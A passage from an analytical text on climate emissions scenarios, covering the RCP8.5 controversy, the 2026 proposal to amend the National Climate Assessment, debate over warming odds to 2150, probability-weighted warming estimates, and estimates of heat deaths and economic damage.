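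Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that the close match was due in large part to land-use emissions, which are hard to measure, while fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. Fossil fuel emissions are the better indicator of whether the world is on course for RCP8.5, because the tripling of emissions in that pathway comes mostly from coal, oil and gas.

Later data support RCP8.5's critics. Carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% in the decade before RCP8.5 appeared in 2011, and coal use by nearly 50%, so the pathway looked like a continuation of recent history. Growth then slowed. According to McSweeney and colleagues, emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. That doesn't show that the world will follow RCP4.5 to 2100. Schwalm and colleagues had a stronger case about the near term, because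 the pathways produce similar warming for the first few decades, and the choice between them matters little for a drain designed to last until 2040.

### The White House order and the President's post

By 2025 critics of climate policy were using the argument about RCP8.5 for their own purposes. Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy programme for a second Trump term, called for removing "unrealistic climate scenarios" based on RCP8.5 from the Environmental Protection Agency's work on the first day of that term. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Restoring gold-standard science", which listed RCP8.5 among cases where the previous government had used scientific information "in a highly misleading manner".

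Most of what the order states about RCP8.5 is right. It describes the pathway as a worst case that relies on very unlikely assumptions, including coal use that exceeds some estimates of recoverable reserves, which is close to what Hausfather and Peters had written. It also correctly notes that scientists had warned against presenting the pathway as likely. But the order complains that agencies used RCP8.5 to assess the possible effects of climate change "in a 'higher' warming scenario", and it isn't misleading to study a high scenario and call it high. To support the accusation, the White House needed cases in which agencies had described RCP8.5 as the expected outcome, and the passage gives none.

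Trump went much further after the CMIP7 scenarios came out. On 16 May 2026 he posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social and claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

The committee, presumably the IPCC, had made no such admission, and it did not produce the new scenarios. The projections for RCP8.5 would be wrong only if emissions followed the pathway and the warming failed to match. Van Vuuren and colleagues had judged that emissions would not follow it, which does not change the calculation of what would happen if they did. Trump declared the scenario false because he read it as a forecast, as many of the campaigners he was mocking had done.

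His claim had some basis. Scientists had dropped the pathway's emissions as implausible, and for years other people had used results from it to frighten the public without mentioning the assumptions behind them. If he had written that RCP8.5 was never the likely future, van Vuuren would have agreed with him.

News coverage added its own errors, several of which McSweeney and colleagues collected. The *New York Post* described the IPCC as "quietly" adjusting its scenarios, and *The Australian* reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", though the designers had published their draft for anyone to criticise. Outside the right-wing press, the American Geophysical Union's magazine *Eos* also treated the scenarios as the IPCC's in the headline *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, though the article correctly explains that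 RCP8.5 was never a forecast. The IPCC was partly responsible for this confusion because it had asked for the RCPs in 2006, even though others built them.

Some scientists responded with an account that is also too simple. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on physical science, presented the end of the old high scenarios as evidence that climate policies work. Pielke disputes this in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, and he has a fair point. Hausfather's own rough estimate attributes less than half of the gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current path to real progress, some of which came from cheap solar panels as well as climate laws. Crediting policy with the whole drop assumes that the world was once heading for RCP8.5, which repeats the original mistake of reading the scenario as a forecast.

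### The proposal to amend the National Climate Assessment

On 25 August 2026 the US Global Change Research Program, which prepares the National Climate Assessment, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposed amending the assessment's fifth edition. The proposal, hosted on the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's website, is subtitled "Implausible High-Emission Scenario Dependence, Gold Standard Science, and Observational Grounding".

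*Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026) reports that the notice tells federal agencies not to treat the worst-case scenarios as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant". *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) describes the proposal as a set of caveats, while the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026), describes it, in effect, as the removal of the two scenarios. The quoted wording fits the description of caveats better, since it restricts how agencies may use the findings. But agencies have little use for findings they may not treat as relevant to policy, even if those findings remain published.

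Five of the six forbidden descriptions are uncontroversially wrong. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, Robert Kopp (2026) wants the whole proposal withdrawn but agrees that the 8.5 pathways are not expected, likely or central. He cites projections from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, which give a 0.5% chance that forcing in 2100 will exceed 8.5 watts per square metre.

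Dessler searched the assessment for "RCP8.5" and "SSP5-8.5" and found 113 mentions in 98 passages, none of which calls the pathway business as usual or anything like it. Of these passages, 84 describe it as a very high scenario, six describe it as a high one, and eight don't describe it in the sentence itself. The proposal therefore corrects a labelling mistake that the assessment did not make. According to Kopp, it also introduces one by repeatedly calling the pathways "high", a term that the assessment reserves for RCP6.0 and SSP3-7.0.

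The better argument for the amendment concerns how heavily the assessment relies on the pathways, which a count of labels doesn't show. In *Exclusive: White House ditches outdated climate nightmares for real world policy*, published by the conservative news site The Daily Wire, one of the amendment's defenders said that these scenarios began as stress tests for climate models but "became kind of the business as usual idea", and that the impact statements in many chapters, perhaps most, rest on them. If a chapter gives crop losses only for a very high scenario, the correct label doesn't help a farm agency much, because the agency still has no number for the more likely case. Neither Dessler nor the defender shows how many findings have this problem, and a useful amendment would have listed them.

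The proposal is wrong to forbid the sixth description, "policy-relevant". As Kopp points out, engineers and emergency planners routinely prepare for events they don't expect. A flood defence is relevant to policy even if the flood it is built for probably won't come this year.

There is also a technical reason to keep the runs. Much of the assessment reports impacts by warming level rather than by emissions pathway. Researchers take a climate model's run and find the years in which global warming averages, say, 3 °C. They record the rainfall or heat in each US region during those years, repeat this for other models, and compare the results, which largely don't depend on the emissions that led to 3 °C. But the method can only use models that reach the warming level, and many don't reach 4 °C by 2100 under moderate emissions. Kopp explains that more models reach it in the 8.5 runs, which makes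 the estimates for 4 °C more reliable. The method works less well for things that respond slowly, such as ice sheets, because the speed of warming affects them as well as the level.

Separate groups of modellers simulate ice sheets, using output from the main climate models. RealClimate (2026), a site run by climate scientists, describes how these groups used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 to bracket the possibilities. Without RCP8.5, they would lose the upper end of that range. The post adds that lower emissions can produce the same impact if the climate is more sensitive or the carbon cycle amplifies the warming, which is why climate modellers met the dispute over storylines with a "collective shrug".

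Dessler estimated how often moderate emissions could produce the warming of the old worst case. He ran a simple climate model under the moderate pathway SSP2-4.5 with 841 different settings, all consistent with observed warming. In 0.5% of the runs, the warming exceeded the median for SSP5-8.5. He concludes that the temperatures of the old worst case remain plausible even if its emissions don't. The result supports this only weakly, since 0.5% of 841 is about four runs. It justifies keeping SSP5-8.5 as an outer bound, but not treating its warming as a serious expectation. Dessler also rounds the SSP5-8.5 median to "around 4 °C", which is considerably easier to reach than the 4.6 °C in 2100 that Hausfather found with a similar ensemble.

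The proposal is also lopsided because it contains no matching caveat for the lowest scenarios, as Pacenza and colleagues note. Yet according to the projections Kopp cites, the assessment's lowest scenario is even less likely than its highest. A government worried about implausible scenarios in general would have added caveats to both.

Critics also objected to the procedure. The programme allowed 15 days for comments, until 9 September, limited each to 3,500 words and said it would not reply. It did not name the authors or any reviewers, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026), in which the California Attorney General's Office announced a joint objection by several states. Kopp would rather leave the question of scenarios to the sixth assessment, with its normal peer review. That is the right place in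 principle, but the administration stopped work on the sixth assessment in April 2025 and dismissed the people drafting it.

### The quarrel over 2150

On 22 September 2026 the *New York Times* published "Climate Catastrophe Is Still on the Table", an essay by the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather. They accepted that RCP8.5 was falling out of use but argued that high-end *warming* was still possible, and they gave odds for it up to 2150.

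Hausfather calculated those odds by running extended pathways through the simple climate model he had used for 2100 and counting how many of its 841 versions exceeded each level of warming. The integrated assessment models stop in 2100, so the scenario developers extend each pathway by fixed rules, as far as 2500. The extensions Hausfather used were "indicative" and may differ from the final ones.

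He has published more than one set of results. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, a post that accompanied the essay, gives higher odds than his explainer of 1 September:

| Warming by 2150 | Explainer, 1 September | *New York Times* essay, 22 September | Accompanying post, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, above 3 °C | Median crosses around 2110 | Three in four | 77% |
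| Medium, above 4 °C | About 25% | About 25% | About 30% |
| Medium, above 5 °C | Not given | Not given | 6% |
| High, above 4 °C | About 60% | Not given | About 70% |
| High, above 5 °C | About 20% | Not given | 30% |

The essay and the post, published on the same day, give different odds of passing 4 °C under the same scenario. Hausfather doesn't explain the difference. The explainer counts a warming level as crossed only when the 20-year average passes it, and if the post uses a different rule, that might account for some of the gap. A difference of five or ten percentage points hardly alters the argument, but it suggests that such figures are only approximate.

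Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, accused the two of bringing RCP8.5 back by stealth. He first objected to their essay's reference to new "forecasts" from the climate science community. He said these were Hausfather's own calculations, made before results from the detailed climate models were available, and were neither forecasts nor the community's work.

He is right on both counts. The 25% is the share of climate model versions that pass 4 °C if emissions follow Medium to 2100 and its extension after that. It accounts for uncertainty about the climate but not about what people will do. Three weeks earlier, Hausfather himself had warned against treating Medium as a forecast, and he thought it likely that countries would keep strengthening their policies. In 2020 he had asked colleagues not to confuse a scenario with an expectation. The same confusion appeared under his name in the *New York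 Times*, though this time with a far more reasonable scenario.

Pielke mainly objects that nobody has modelled the path from 2100 to 2150. He quotes the scenario paper, in which van Vuuren and colleagues write that the extensions are "decoupled" from the integrated assessment models, because uncertainty about society makes those models less useful beyond this century. The extensions are meant for studying slow processes in the Earth system. Pielke concludes that they provide no basis even for plausible projections.

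That goes too far, because the Medium scenario still has emissions of 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, and warming continues for as long as emissions stay well above zero. Halting it in 2100 would require stopping nearly all emissions at once, which is a stranger assumption than a gradual decline. Pielke calculates that the extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes by 2150, or 26 billion a year on average, so it already assumes that emissions fall. The detailed climate models will also run to 2150 as a standard part of the new round, partly because children born in the coming decades may live to see that date. Stopping every graph in 2100 hides warming that those children would experience.

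The essay's more modest claims don't depend on the extensions. Under the Medium scenario, the odds of passing 3 °C by 2100 are about even, and Hausfather puts the odds of reaching 4 °C by then at around 3%. Pielke misreports the essay when he writes that it gives its 3 °C future a 75% likelihood "this century". The passage he goes on to quote gives 75% by 2150 and even odds by 2100.

His case is strongest on High. Its emissions are still rising in 2150, and by then, according to Pielke, they add up to about as much carbon dioxide as RCP8.5 would have emitted by 2100, which would explain why the temperatures are similar. High requires governments to roll back climate policy and emissions to grow for the rest of this century, then for another 50 years that no energy model has examined. Hausfather states the condition before he gives his 30% chance of 5 °C, so the charge of smuggling is unfair.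 But van Vuuren and colleagues designed High to explore the edge of what is plausible, and a percentage for the far end of it is an estimate of how the climate might respond, not of how likely the path is.

The two also disagree about whether such a path could happen. Hausfather points to the United States, where the government has subsidised fossil fuels and obstructed clean energy. Pielke replied in a comment under the post that the rate at which the US economy decarbonises hasn't changed in many decades. If so, government policy may have less effect than Hausfather fears or supporters of clean energy hope. There would also be less reason to expect new policies to cut emissions quickly in a world that had warmed by nearly 3 °C by 2100 under the Medium scenario.

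## From a set of scenarios to the probability of a given warming

The odds that Hausfather and Pielke argued over all depend on which scenario emissions follow. The 25% chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 applies if emissions follow the Medium scenario. The chance of passing 5 °C by then, which Hausfather has put at both 20% and 30%, applies if they follow the High scenario. An engineer planning a reservoir needs the overall chance of 4 °C, which also depends on how likely each scenario is.

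### The calculation

The law of total probability combines the two kinds of odds:

P(warming over 4 °C) = Σ P(over 4 °C | scenario) × P(scenario)

To find the probability of passing 4 °C, one multiplies the chance of passing it under each scenario by the chance that the world follows that scenario, then adds up the results. Climate models are used to estimate the chance of passing 4 °C under each scenario, but there is no official estimate of how likely each scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave that to other researchers. The IPCC has come closest, writing in its 2021 report that the likelihood of pathways such as SSP5-8.5 "is considered low".

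Hausfather found that about 3% of his climate model versions passed 4 °C in 2100 under Medium. He doesn't give this figure for the other scenarios, but his medians and ranges allow an estimate. Under High, the median is 3.3 °C and the range is 2.6 to 4.4 °C, which extends further above the median than below it. A lognormal curve, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, has the same lopsided shape. Fitted to High's median and upper limit, it has 14% of its area above 4 °C. As a check, the same method gives just under 4% for Medium, close to Hausfather's 3%. It gives about 80% for SSP5-8.5 and less than 0.1% for Low, in which countries rapidly strengthen their policies and median warming is 1.8 °C.

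The scenarios' probabilities have to come from another source. The two sets of weights below are invented, one for someone who expects climate policy to hold or improve and one for someone who thinks a rollback is a serious possibility.

| Scenario | Chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 | Optimistic weight | Contribution | Pessimistic weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 30% | 4.2% |
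| Medium | 3% | 60% | 1.8% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Low | Near zero | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 6.0% |

With the optimistic weights, more than half of the risk comes from the Medium scenario, where emissions are unremarkable but the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive. With the pessimistic weights, 70% comes from the High scenario. The same method puts the chance of 3 °C of warming at roughly a third with the optimistic weights and nearly a half with the pessimistic ones.

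The total also depends heavily on the weight given to the old worst case, SSP5-8.5. In the optimistic weighting, shifting 5% of the weight from Medium to SSP5-8.5 would more than double the total, to about 7%. But the Resources for the Future projections that Kopp cites give only a 0.5% chance of forcing above 8.5 watts per square metre, and a weight of 0.5% would add 0.4 percentage points.

The example has two simplifications. Real emissions will not match any published pathway, so High has to stand for every future closer to it than to Medium, including some with emissions above High. That makes the totals slightly too low. The example also assumes that emissions don't depend on how sensitive the climate is. If the climate is very sensitive, early disasters might push governments to cut emissions faster, which would make the combination of high emissions and high sensitivity less likely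 than the multiplication implies.

### What stays uncertain for a given emissions path

Even if future carbon dioxide emissions were known exactly, the resulting warming would remain uncertain, mainly because climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle's response are not known precisely.

For carbon dioxide alone, a standard approximation of the eventual warming is

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ 280)

where S is climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is roughly the concentration before industrialisation. Each doubling of the concentration adds S degrees. At 700 parts per million the logarithm is 1.32. Hausfather's 841 model versions have a median sensitivity of 3 °C, and 90% of them fall between 2.0 and 5.1 °C. A concentration of 700 parts per million would therefore eventually cause 4.0 °C of warming at the median sensitivity, but 2.6 °C at the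 bottom of that range and 6.7 °C at the top. Warming in 2100 would be lower, because the deep ocean takes centuries to heat up.

Clouds account for much of the spread. Low clouds over the oceans reflect sunlight, and researchers disagree about how much of this cloud cover would disappear in a warmer world.

The carbon cycle determines how much emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air. Land and sea currently absorb roughly half of it. Warmer water dissolves less carbon dioxide, and warmer soils and thawing permafrost release more, so the share left in the air will probably grow, though nobody knows by how much. Eventual warming at median sensitivity would be 3.5 °C if the same emissions led to a concentration 10% below 700 parts per million, and 4.4 °C if they led to one 10% above. The 10% is only an illustration, but the resulting range suggests that sensitivity is the larger unknown.

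The new climate runs that start from emissions will include this uncertainty, but a model that calculates its own carbon dioxide concentration can drift from the measured one before the future part of the run begins. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modellers to report this drift rather than correct it, because it shows how well the model simulates the carbon cycle. They also ask centres that start from emissions to repeat at least one scenario with prescribed carbon dioxide concentrations, to show how much the carbon cycle adds to the spread of results. The core experiments still use prescribed concentrations of methane and nitrous oxide.

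Fairly small differences between climate models can change the odds substantially. Hausfather notes that, for the hottest of the older scenarios, his set-up produces 0.1 to 0.3 °C less warming late in the century than the IPCC's assessment. If the High scenario's median warming were 0.2 °C higher, its chance of passing 4 °C would rise from 14% to about 22%.

### How well climate models have done

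An old projection can miss the observed warming because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions or because the model responds wrongly to emissions. Hausfather, Henri Drake and colleagues separated these errors in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020). Of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, ten agreed with later observations within the margin of error. The researchers then compared warming per unit of forcing, which removes most of the error from wrong emissions, and 14 of the 17 agreed.

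The best-known inaccurate projection is the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, in which the world warmed about 50% faster than it actually did. Hansen's team assumed higher emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, than actually occurred. A treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons took effect soon afterwards. After adjusting for the actual forcing, the model's warming is close to what happened.

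This is a good record, but it covers only about 1 °C of warming. A model could match that warming and still be wrong about how clouds or permafrost behave at 4 °C. Several of the newer models, built for the IPCC's sixth assessment, had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C and tended to exaggerate recent warming. The IPCC therefore weighed model results against observations instead of taking a plain average. Hausfather's 841 versions likewise had to match past warming and the heat stored in the oceans, so the share of them that passes 4 °C is a more defensible estimate of the probability than a raw count of models.

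### Whether scenarios should have odds

The IPCC published the SRES scenarios in 2000 without probabilities, and its 2001 assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. In a *Nature* commentary, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers cannot judge how serious the danger is without knowing how likely 5.8 °C is. If the people who built the scenarios gave no probabilities, he expected users to make up their own with less knowledge. Some would treat every scenario as equally likely, but then the probability of high warming would depend on how many high-emission scenarios the builders happened to include.

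Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, IIASA researchers who had worked on the SRES report, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain future* (2001). They argued that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated observation, whereas history happens only once and people can change course when they hear a forecast. They concluded that any probabilities assigned to scenarios would be expert opinion presented as measurement. They feared that governments would then dismiss the uncertainty and plan for whichever future the experts favoured.

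Schneider's prediction that users would supply their own odds has held up well, and many in effect put nearly all the weight on RCP8.5. The argument from repetition also rules out too much, since insurers and finance ministries routinely put odds on one-off events, such as a particular country defaulting on its debt. The CMIP7 designers already judge probability, without giving a number, when they require every scenario to have a "non-negligible" likelihood.

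Grübler and Nakićenović's argument about false precision was stronger. Two defensible sets of weights give answers of 3% and 6%, and a report that printed only the average would hide how much of it was opinion. But this supports publishing several sets of weights rather than none.

Granger Morgan and David Keith argue in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008) that the storylines that come with scenarios make matters worse. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to come true, but also easier to picture and so easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had demonstrated this in 1982 with 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the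 Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, since it also requires an invasion, yet the typical estimate for it was more than three times as high.

RCP8.5 has a detailed story, with 12 billion people, slow technical progress, little trade in energy and almost ten times as much coal. If four conditions each had a one-in-three chance and were independent, all four would come true only about 1% of the time. But RCP8.5's emissions are more likely than its story, because societies that developed differently could emit as much. Morgan and Keith also warned that a reader absorbed in one vivid account tends to overlook other routes to the same result. They recommended starting from the quantity that matters, such as emissions in a given year, listing many ways it could turn out high or low, and then estimating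 its probability distribution.

### Probabilistic projections of emissions

Van Vuuren and colleagues cite three recent attempts to produce such distributions. One extrapolates from national statistics, one relies largely on expert opinion, and one simulates public opinion and politics.

In *Country-based rate of emissions reductions should increase by 80% beyond nationally determined contributions*, Liu and Raftery (2021) used only statistics. They treated each country's emissions as the product of its population, economic output per person, and carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output (Common Dreams, 2021). They estimated from past data how each quantity tends to change and how much it varies, simulated many possible futures for every country, and converted the resulting emissions into warming.

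*Limiting warming to 2 C requires emissions reductions 80% above Paris Agreement targets*, a research summary, gives a median forecast of 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, with a likely range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C and a 5% chance of staying below 2 °C. If every country met its pledge under the 2015 Paris Agreement and kept cutting emissions at the same rate after 2030, the chance of staying below 2 °C would rise to 26%. But in the model, the United States had only a 2% chance of meeting its pledge, and China 16%. For an even chance of staying below 2 °C, emissions would have to fall by 1.8% a year, 80% faster than the 1% implied by the pledges.

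The lower end of the likely range is close to 2 °C, and the chance of staying below 2 °C is 5%, so the range looks like a 90% interval. If it is, Liu and Raftery's results imply a chance of a little under 5% that warming will pass 4 °C.

Their method relies only on trends in the data, which ended in 2015. Raftery and other colleagues published an earlier version in 2017, which used data up to 2010 and gave a range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C. The upper end was one degree lower in the 2021 version. Much of the fall in solar and battery costs came after 2015, so the 2021 forecast may already be too high.

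For projections published in 2022, Resources for the Future used statistical models of population and economic growth and asked experts for ranges of future emissions. The experts' ranges allow for changes in policy and technology that a trend line would miss. In the median projection, the world emits 17 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, about 40% of the present amount. The 90% range runs from 62 billion tonnes down to minus 7 billion, which would mean removing more carbon dioxide from the air than people emit.

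These experts expected policy to tighten. Their median is half the Medium scenario's 34 billion tonnes, and the High scenario's 55 billion is near the top of their range. Their distribution can also provide rough weights for the earlier calculation. If emissions above 45 billion tonnes count as High, those below 12 billion as Low and the rest as Medium, the weights are about 15% for High, 40% for Low and 45% for Medium, and the chance of passing 4 °C is roughly 3.5%. This estimate is crude because it uses emissions in a single year and treats even the most extreme futures as no worse than High.

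Frances Moore and colleagues took the third approach in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (2022). Their model represents how people's opinions about climate policy spread, how governments respond to them, and how clean technology gets cheaper as people use more of it. It also allows unusual weather to change opinion, so a warmer climate can lead to lower emissions, an effect that the simple multiplication above leaves out. They used historical data to rule out some combinations of settings, then ran 100,000 simulations that varied the settings. The resulting emissions paths fell into five clusters, with warming in 2100 of 1.8 to 3.6 °C. The largest cluster, with nearly half of the runs, led to about 2.3 °C.

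These figures describe whole clusters, so individual runs could be hotter or cooler. The model is also simplified, and nobody has much data on how strongly a heatwave in one country affects its climate laws ten years later. The share of runs in a cluster depends partly on the ranges that Moore and colleagues allowed for parameters like this.

The three methods disagree most about the middle of the distribution. The optimistic invented weights imply about a 21% chance of staying below 2 °C and the pessimistic ones about 7%, close to Liu and Raftery's 5%. Moore and colleagues, whose most common result is 2.3 °C, are more hopeful than any of these. Estimates for 4 °C differ less. Liu and Raftery's range and the weights derived from Resources for the Future both suggest a chance of between 3 and 5%. All of these methods draw on much the same recent history, so their agreement isn't independent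 confirmation, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims that 4 °C by 2100 is either the expected outcome or impossible.

### How past baselines compared with actual emissions

Baseline scenarios have a worse record than climate models. In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2020), Matthew Burgess and colleagues compared the baselines from the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments with what happened between 2005 and 2017, and with the International Energy Agency's projections to 2040. Ritchie and Pielke, both critics of RCP8.5, were co-authors. Emissions were already below the baselines, and the team expected the gap to widen.

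A baseline assumes no climate policy, so emissions might have fallen below it because policy worked. Burgess and colleagues tested this by splitting emissions into population, output per person, energy used per dollar of output and carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. Up to 2017, slower economic growth than the modellers had assumed explained most of the gap, and climate policy explains little of that shortfall in growth. For the years to 2040, they expected a growing part of the gap to come from coal, because the energy agency projected much less coal use than the baselines assumed. They also thought incomes were unlikely to catch up with the baselines before mid-century.

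Small differences in emissions growth become large over a century. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest figures, greenhouse gas emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but by only 0.8% a year since 2016. Extending the earlier trend from 2016 would have overestimated 2025 emissions by about 8%. By 2100, emissions would have quadrupled from their 2016 level at 1.7% a year, but only about doubled at 0.8%.

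Scenario builders have also underestimated emissions. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in the most fossil-heavy of the SRES scenarios, which did not include China's boom. Recent baselines were too high, but emissions could still exceed future projections.

### Where current policies lead

Two organisations publish yearly estimates of how much the world would warm if current policies continued. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gave its latest figure, 2.8 °C, in October 2026, and Climate Action Tracker, a project that analyses governments' climate policies, gave 2.7 °C in November. The two figures measure different things.

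According to Jendrischik (2026), in *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, UNEP's 2.8 °C is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below in 2100. Warming has a 10% chance of passing 3.4 °C. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of about 2.6 °C and gives around a 2% chance of passing 4 °C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a median of 2.7 °C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. Hausfather's median for the Medium scenario, which also follows current policies, is 2.9 °C. UNEP's implied median is therefore the lowest of the three, although its 2.8 °C figure is higher than Climate Action Tracker's median.

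News reports and headlines usually drop the 66%. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who co-wrote the UNEP report, left out the probability but kept the upper limit when he wrote in a thread that current policies keep warming "below 2.8°C" by 2100. The headline of Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of the report's summary, includes "current policies lead to 2.8C by 2100", which turns the limit into a central estimate. Jendrischik's headline also has the world heading for 2.8 °C, although he explains what the number means in the paragraph just below it.

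A change of 0.1 °C from one year's estimate to the next is too small to show whether the world is doing better or worse, because updates to methods and data can shift the estimate by that much. UNEP's current-policy estimate fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in 2025, but changes in method accounted for 0.1 °C of the fall, according to the abstract of *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Climate Action Tracker's estimate rose from 2.6 °C in 2025 to 2.7 °C in 2026, returning to its 2021 to 2024 level, according to *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026). Climate Action Tracker attributes the rise mostly to updated historical data and refined projections rather than to major policy changes.

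Neither estimate is a forecast, because policies will change. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all of the growth in global demand in 2025 and that emissions could be close to a peak, but also that the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their climate action. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, out of a total of 58.4 billion, but the uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way. Emissions from fossil fuels were still rising. The overall drop came from land use, partly because fires burned less forest.

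Countries' pledges help indicate how much weight to give the Low scenario. If countries fully carried out their new pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15% below the 2025 level. UNEP's pathway for staying below 2 °C requires a 24% cut, although the range across models is 9 to 51%. Many countries aren't on course to meet even their pledges, so the 30% given to Low in the optimistic weights looks high unless policy tightens considerably in the next few years.

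## From degrees of warming to deaths and lost output

Current policies would probably warm the world by 2.5 to 3 °C by 2100. To estimate the effects on people, researchers fit impact models to records from recent decades, when the world was never much more than 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. They then apply the models to a climate that no modern society has experienced.

### Counting people in hot places

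The simplest impact figures are counts of people exposed to a hazard, with no estimate of what happens to them. Kemp and colleagues overlaid maps of future temperature and population and found that by about 2070 around two billion people could live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C. About 30 million people live in such places now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

The two billion figure counts people exposed to a yearly average above 29 °C, not how many of them would die or move away. Thirty million people already live with such heat, so 29 °C is not a limit of survival. A threshold also exaggerates small changes. If a city of five million warms from 28.9 to 29.1 °C, all its residents join the count, though their climate has hardly changed. But a yearly average can hide a humid heatwave that kills thousands in a city well below the threshold.

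The figure of two billion also depends on the scenario. Kemp and colleagues used SSP3-7.0, which combines warming of 2.8 °C by about 2070 with fast population growth. Hausfather's median for the Medium scenario doesn't reach 2.8 °C until near the end of the century, and that scenario has a smaller population. The 2070 figure would therefore probably be lower under current policies, even if every step of the calculation is right.

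### From exposure to deaths

To estimate deaths, researchers compare past death records with the weather and work out how the death rate changes on cold, mild and hot days. They then apply that relationship to the temperatures in a future scenario and in a world without further warming, and take the difference.

In *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits* (2022), Tamma Carleton, Amir Jina and colleagues used records from 40 countries to estimate how climate change affects deaths worldwide. Very cold and very hot days both raised the death rate, especially among older people. Heat killed fewer people where incomes were higher or where residents were used to it.

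Carleton and colleagues estimated that the warming in RCP8.5 would cause 221 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people in 2100 if people were as vulnerable to heat then as they are today. Allowing for rising incomes and adaptation lowered the estimate to 73. They valued the cost of adaptation as equivalent to another 12 deaths, which brings the total to 85.

Turning a rate into a number of deaths requires a population, which is 12 billion in RCP8.5 but only about seven billion in SSP5-8.5:

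| Assumption about vulnerability | Extra deaths per 100,000 | With 12 billion people | With 7 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 221 | 27 million a year | 15 million a year |
| Higher incomes and adaptation | 73 | 9 million a year | 5 million a year |

The table varies only the population size. A rich world of seven billion would also have a different death rate, because its people would be older and better protected. Even so, someone could honestly report either 5 million or 27 million deaths a year for the same emissions pathway. For comparison, about 60 million people now die each year from all causes.

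Emissions affect the total even more than adaptation does. Under RCP4.5, it falls from 85 to 14. This is proportionally much larger than the drop in warming, because the most dangerous days increase fastest as the climate warms.

These numbers are terrible but far below the thresholds Kemp and colleagues use for a global catastrophe. Even without any births, 73 deaths per 100,000 a year would take 137 years to reduce the population by 10%. But Carleton and colleagues counted deaths that follow from temperature under otherwise normal conditions, so we can't tell from their records what would happen if food supplies or governments failed.

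In *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change, demographic and adaptation scenarios in 854 European cities* (2025), Pierre Masselot and colleagues estimated that climate change would cause 2.3 million extra deaths from 2015 to 2099 under SSP3-7.0 without adaptation, or about 28,000 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the total is 0.3 to 4.8 million. These figures already subtract the deaths that milder winters would prevent. Even with the risk from heat halved, the added heat deaths outnumbered the cold deaths avoided.

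### Damage functions

A damage function is a formula that gives the share of economic output lost at each level of warming. The best known comes from DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus. In its 2016 version,

share of output lost = 0.00236 × T²

where T is warming in degrees. At 3 °C the loss is 2.1%.

Economists have two main ways to obtain such a formula. They can add up separate estimates for farming, flooding, health and so on, or they can compare a country's total output in warm and cool years. Both methods are difficult. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet on the costs of climate change, lists gains, such as lower heating bills and fewer deaths from cold, as well as losses. One region's loss may be another's gain, for example when a factory moves inland. Some costs, such as cooling, recur every year, while others, such as moving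 a port, occur once.

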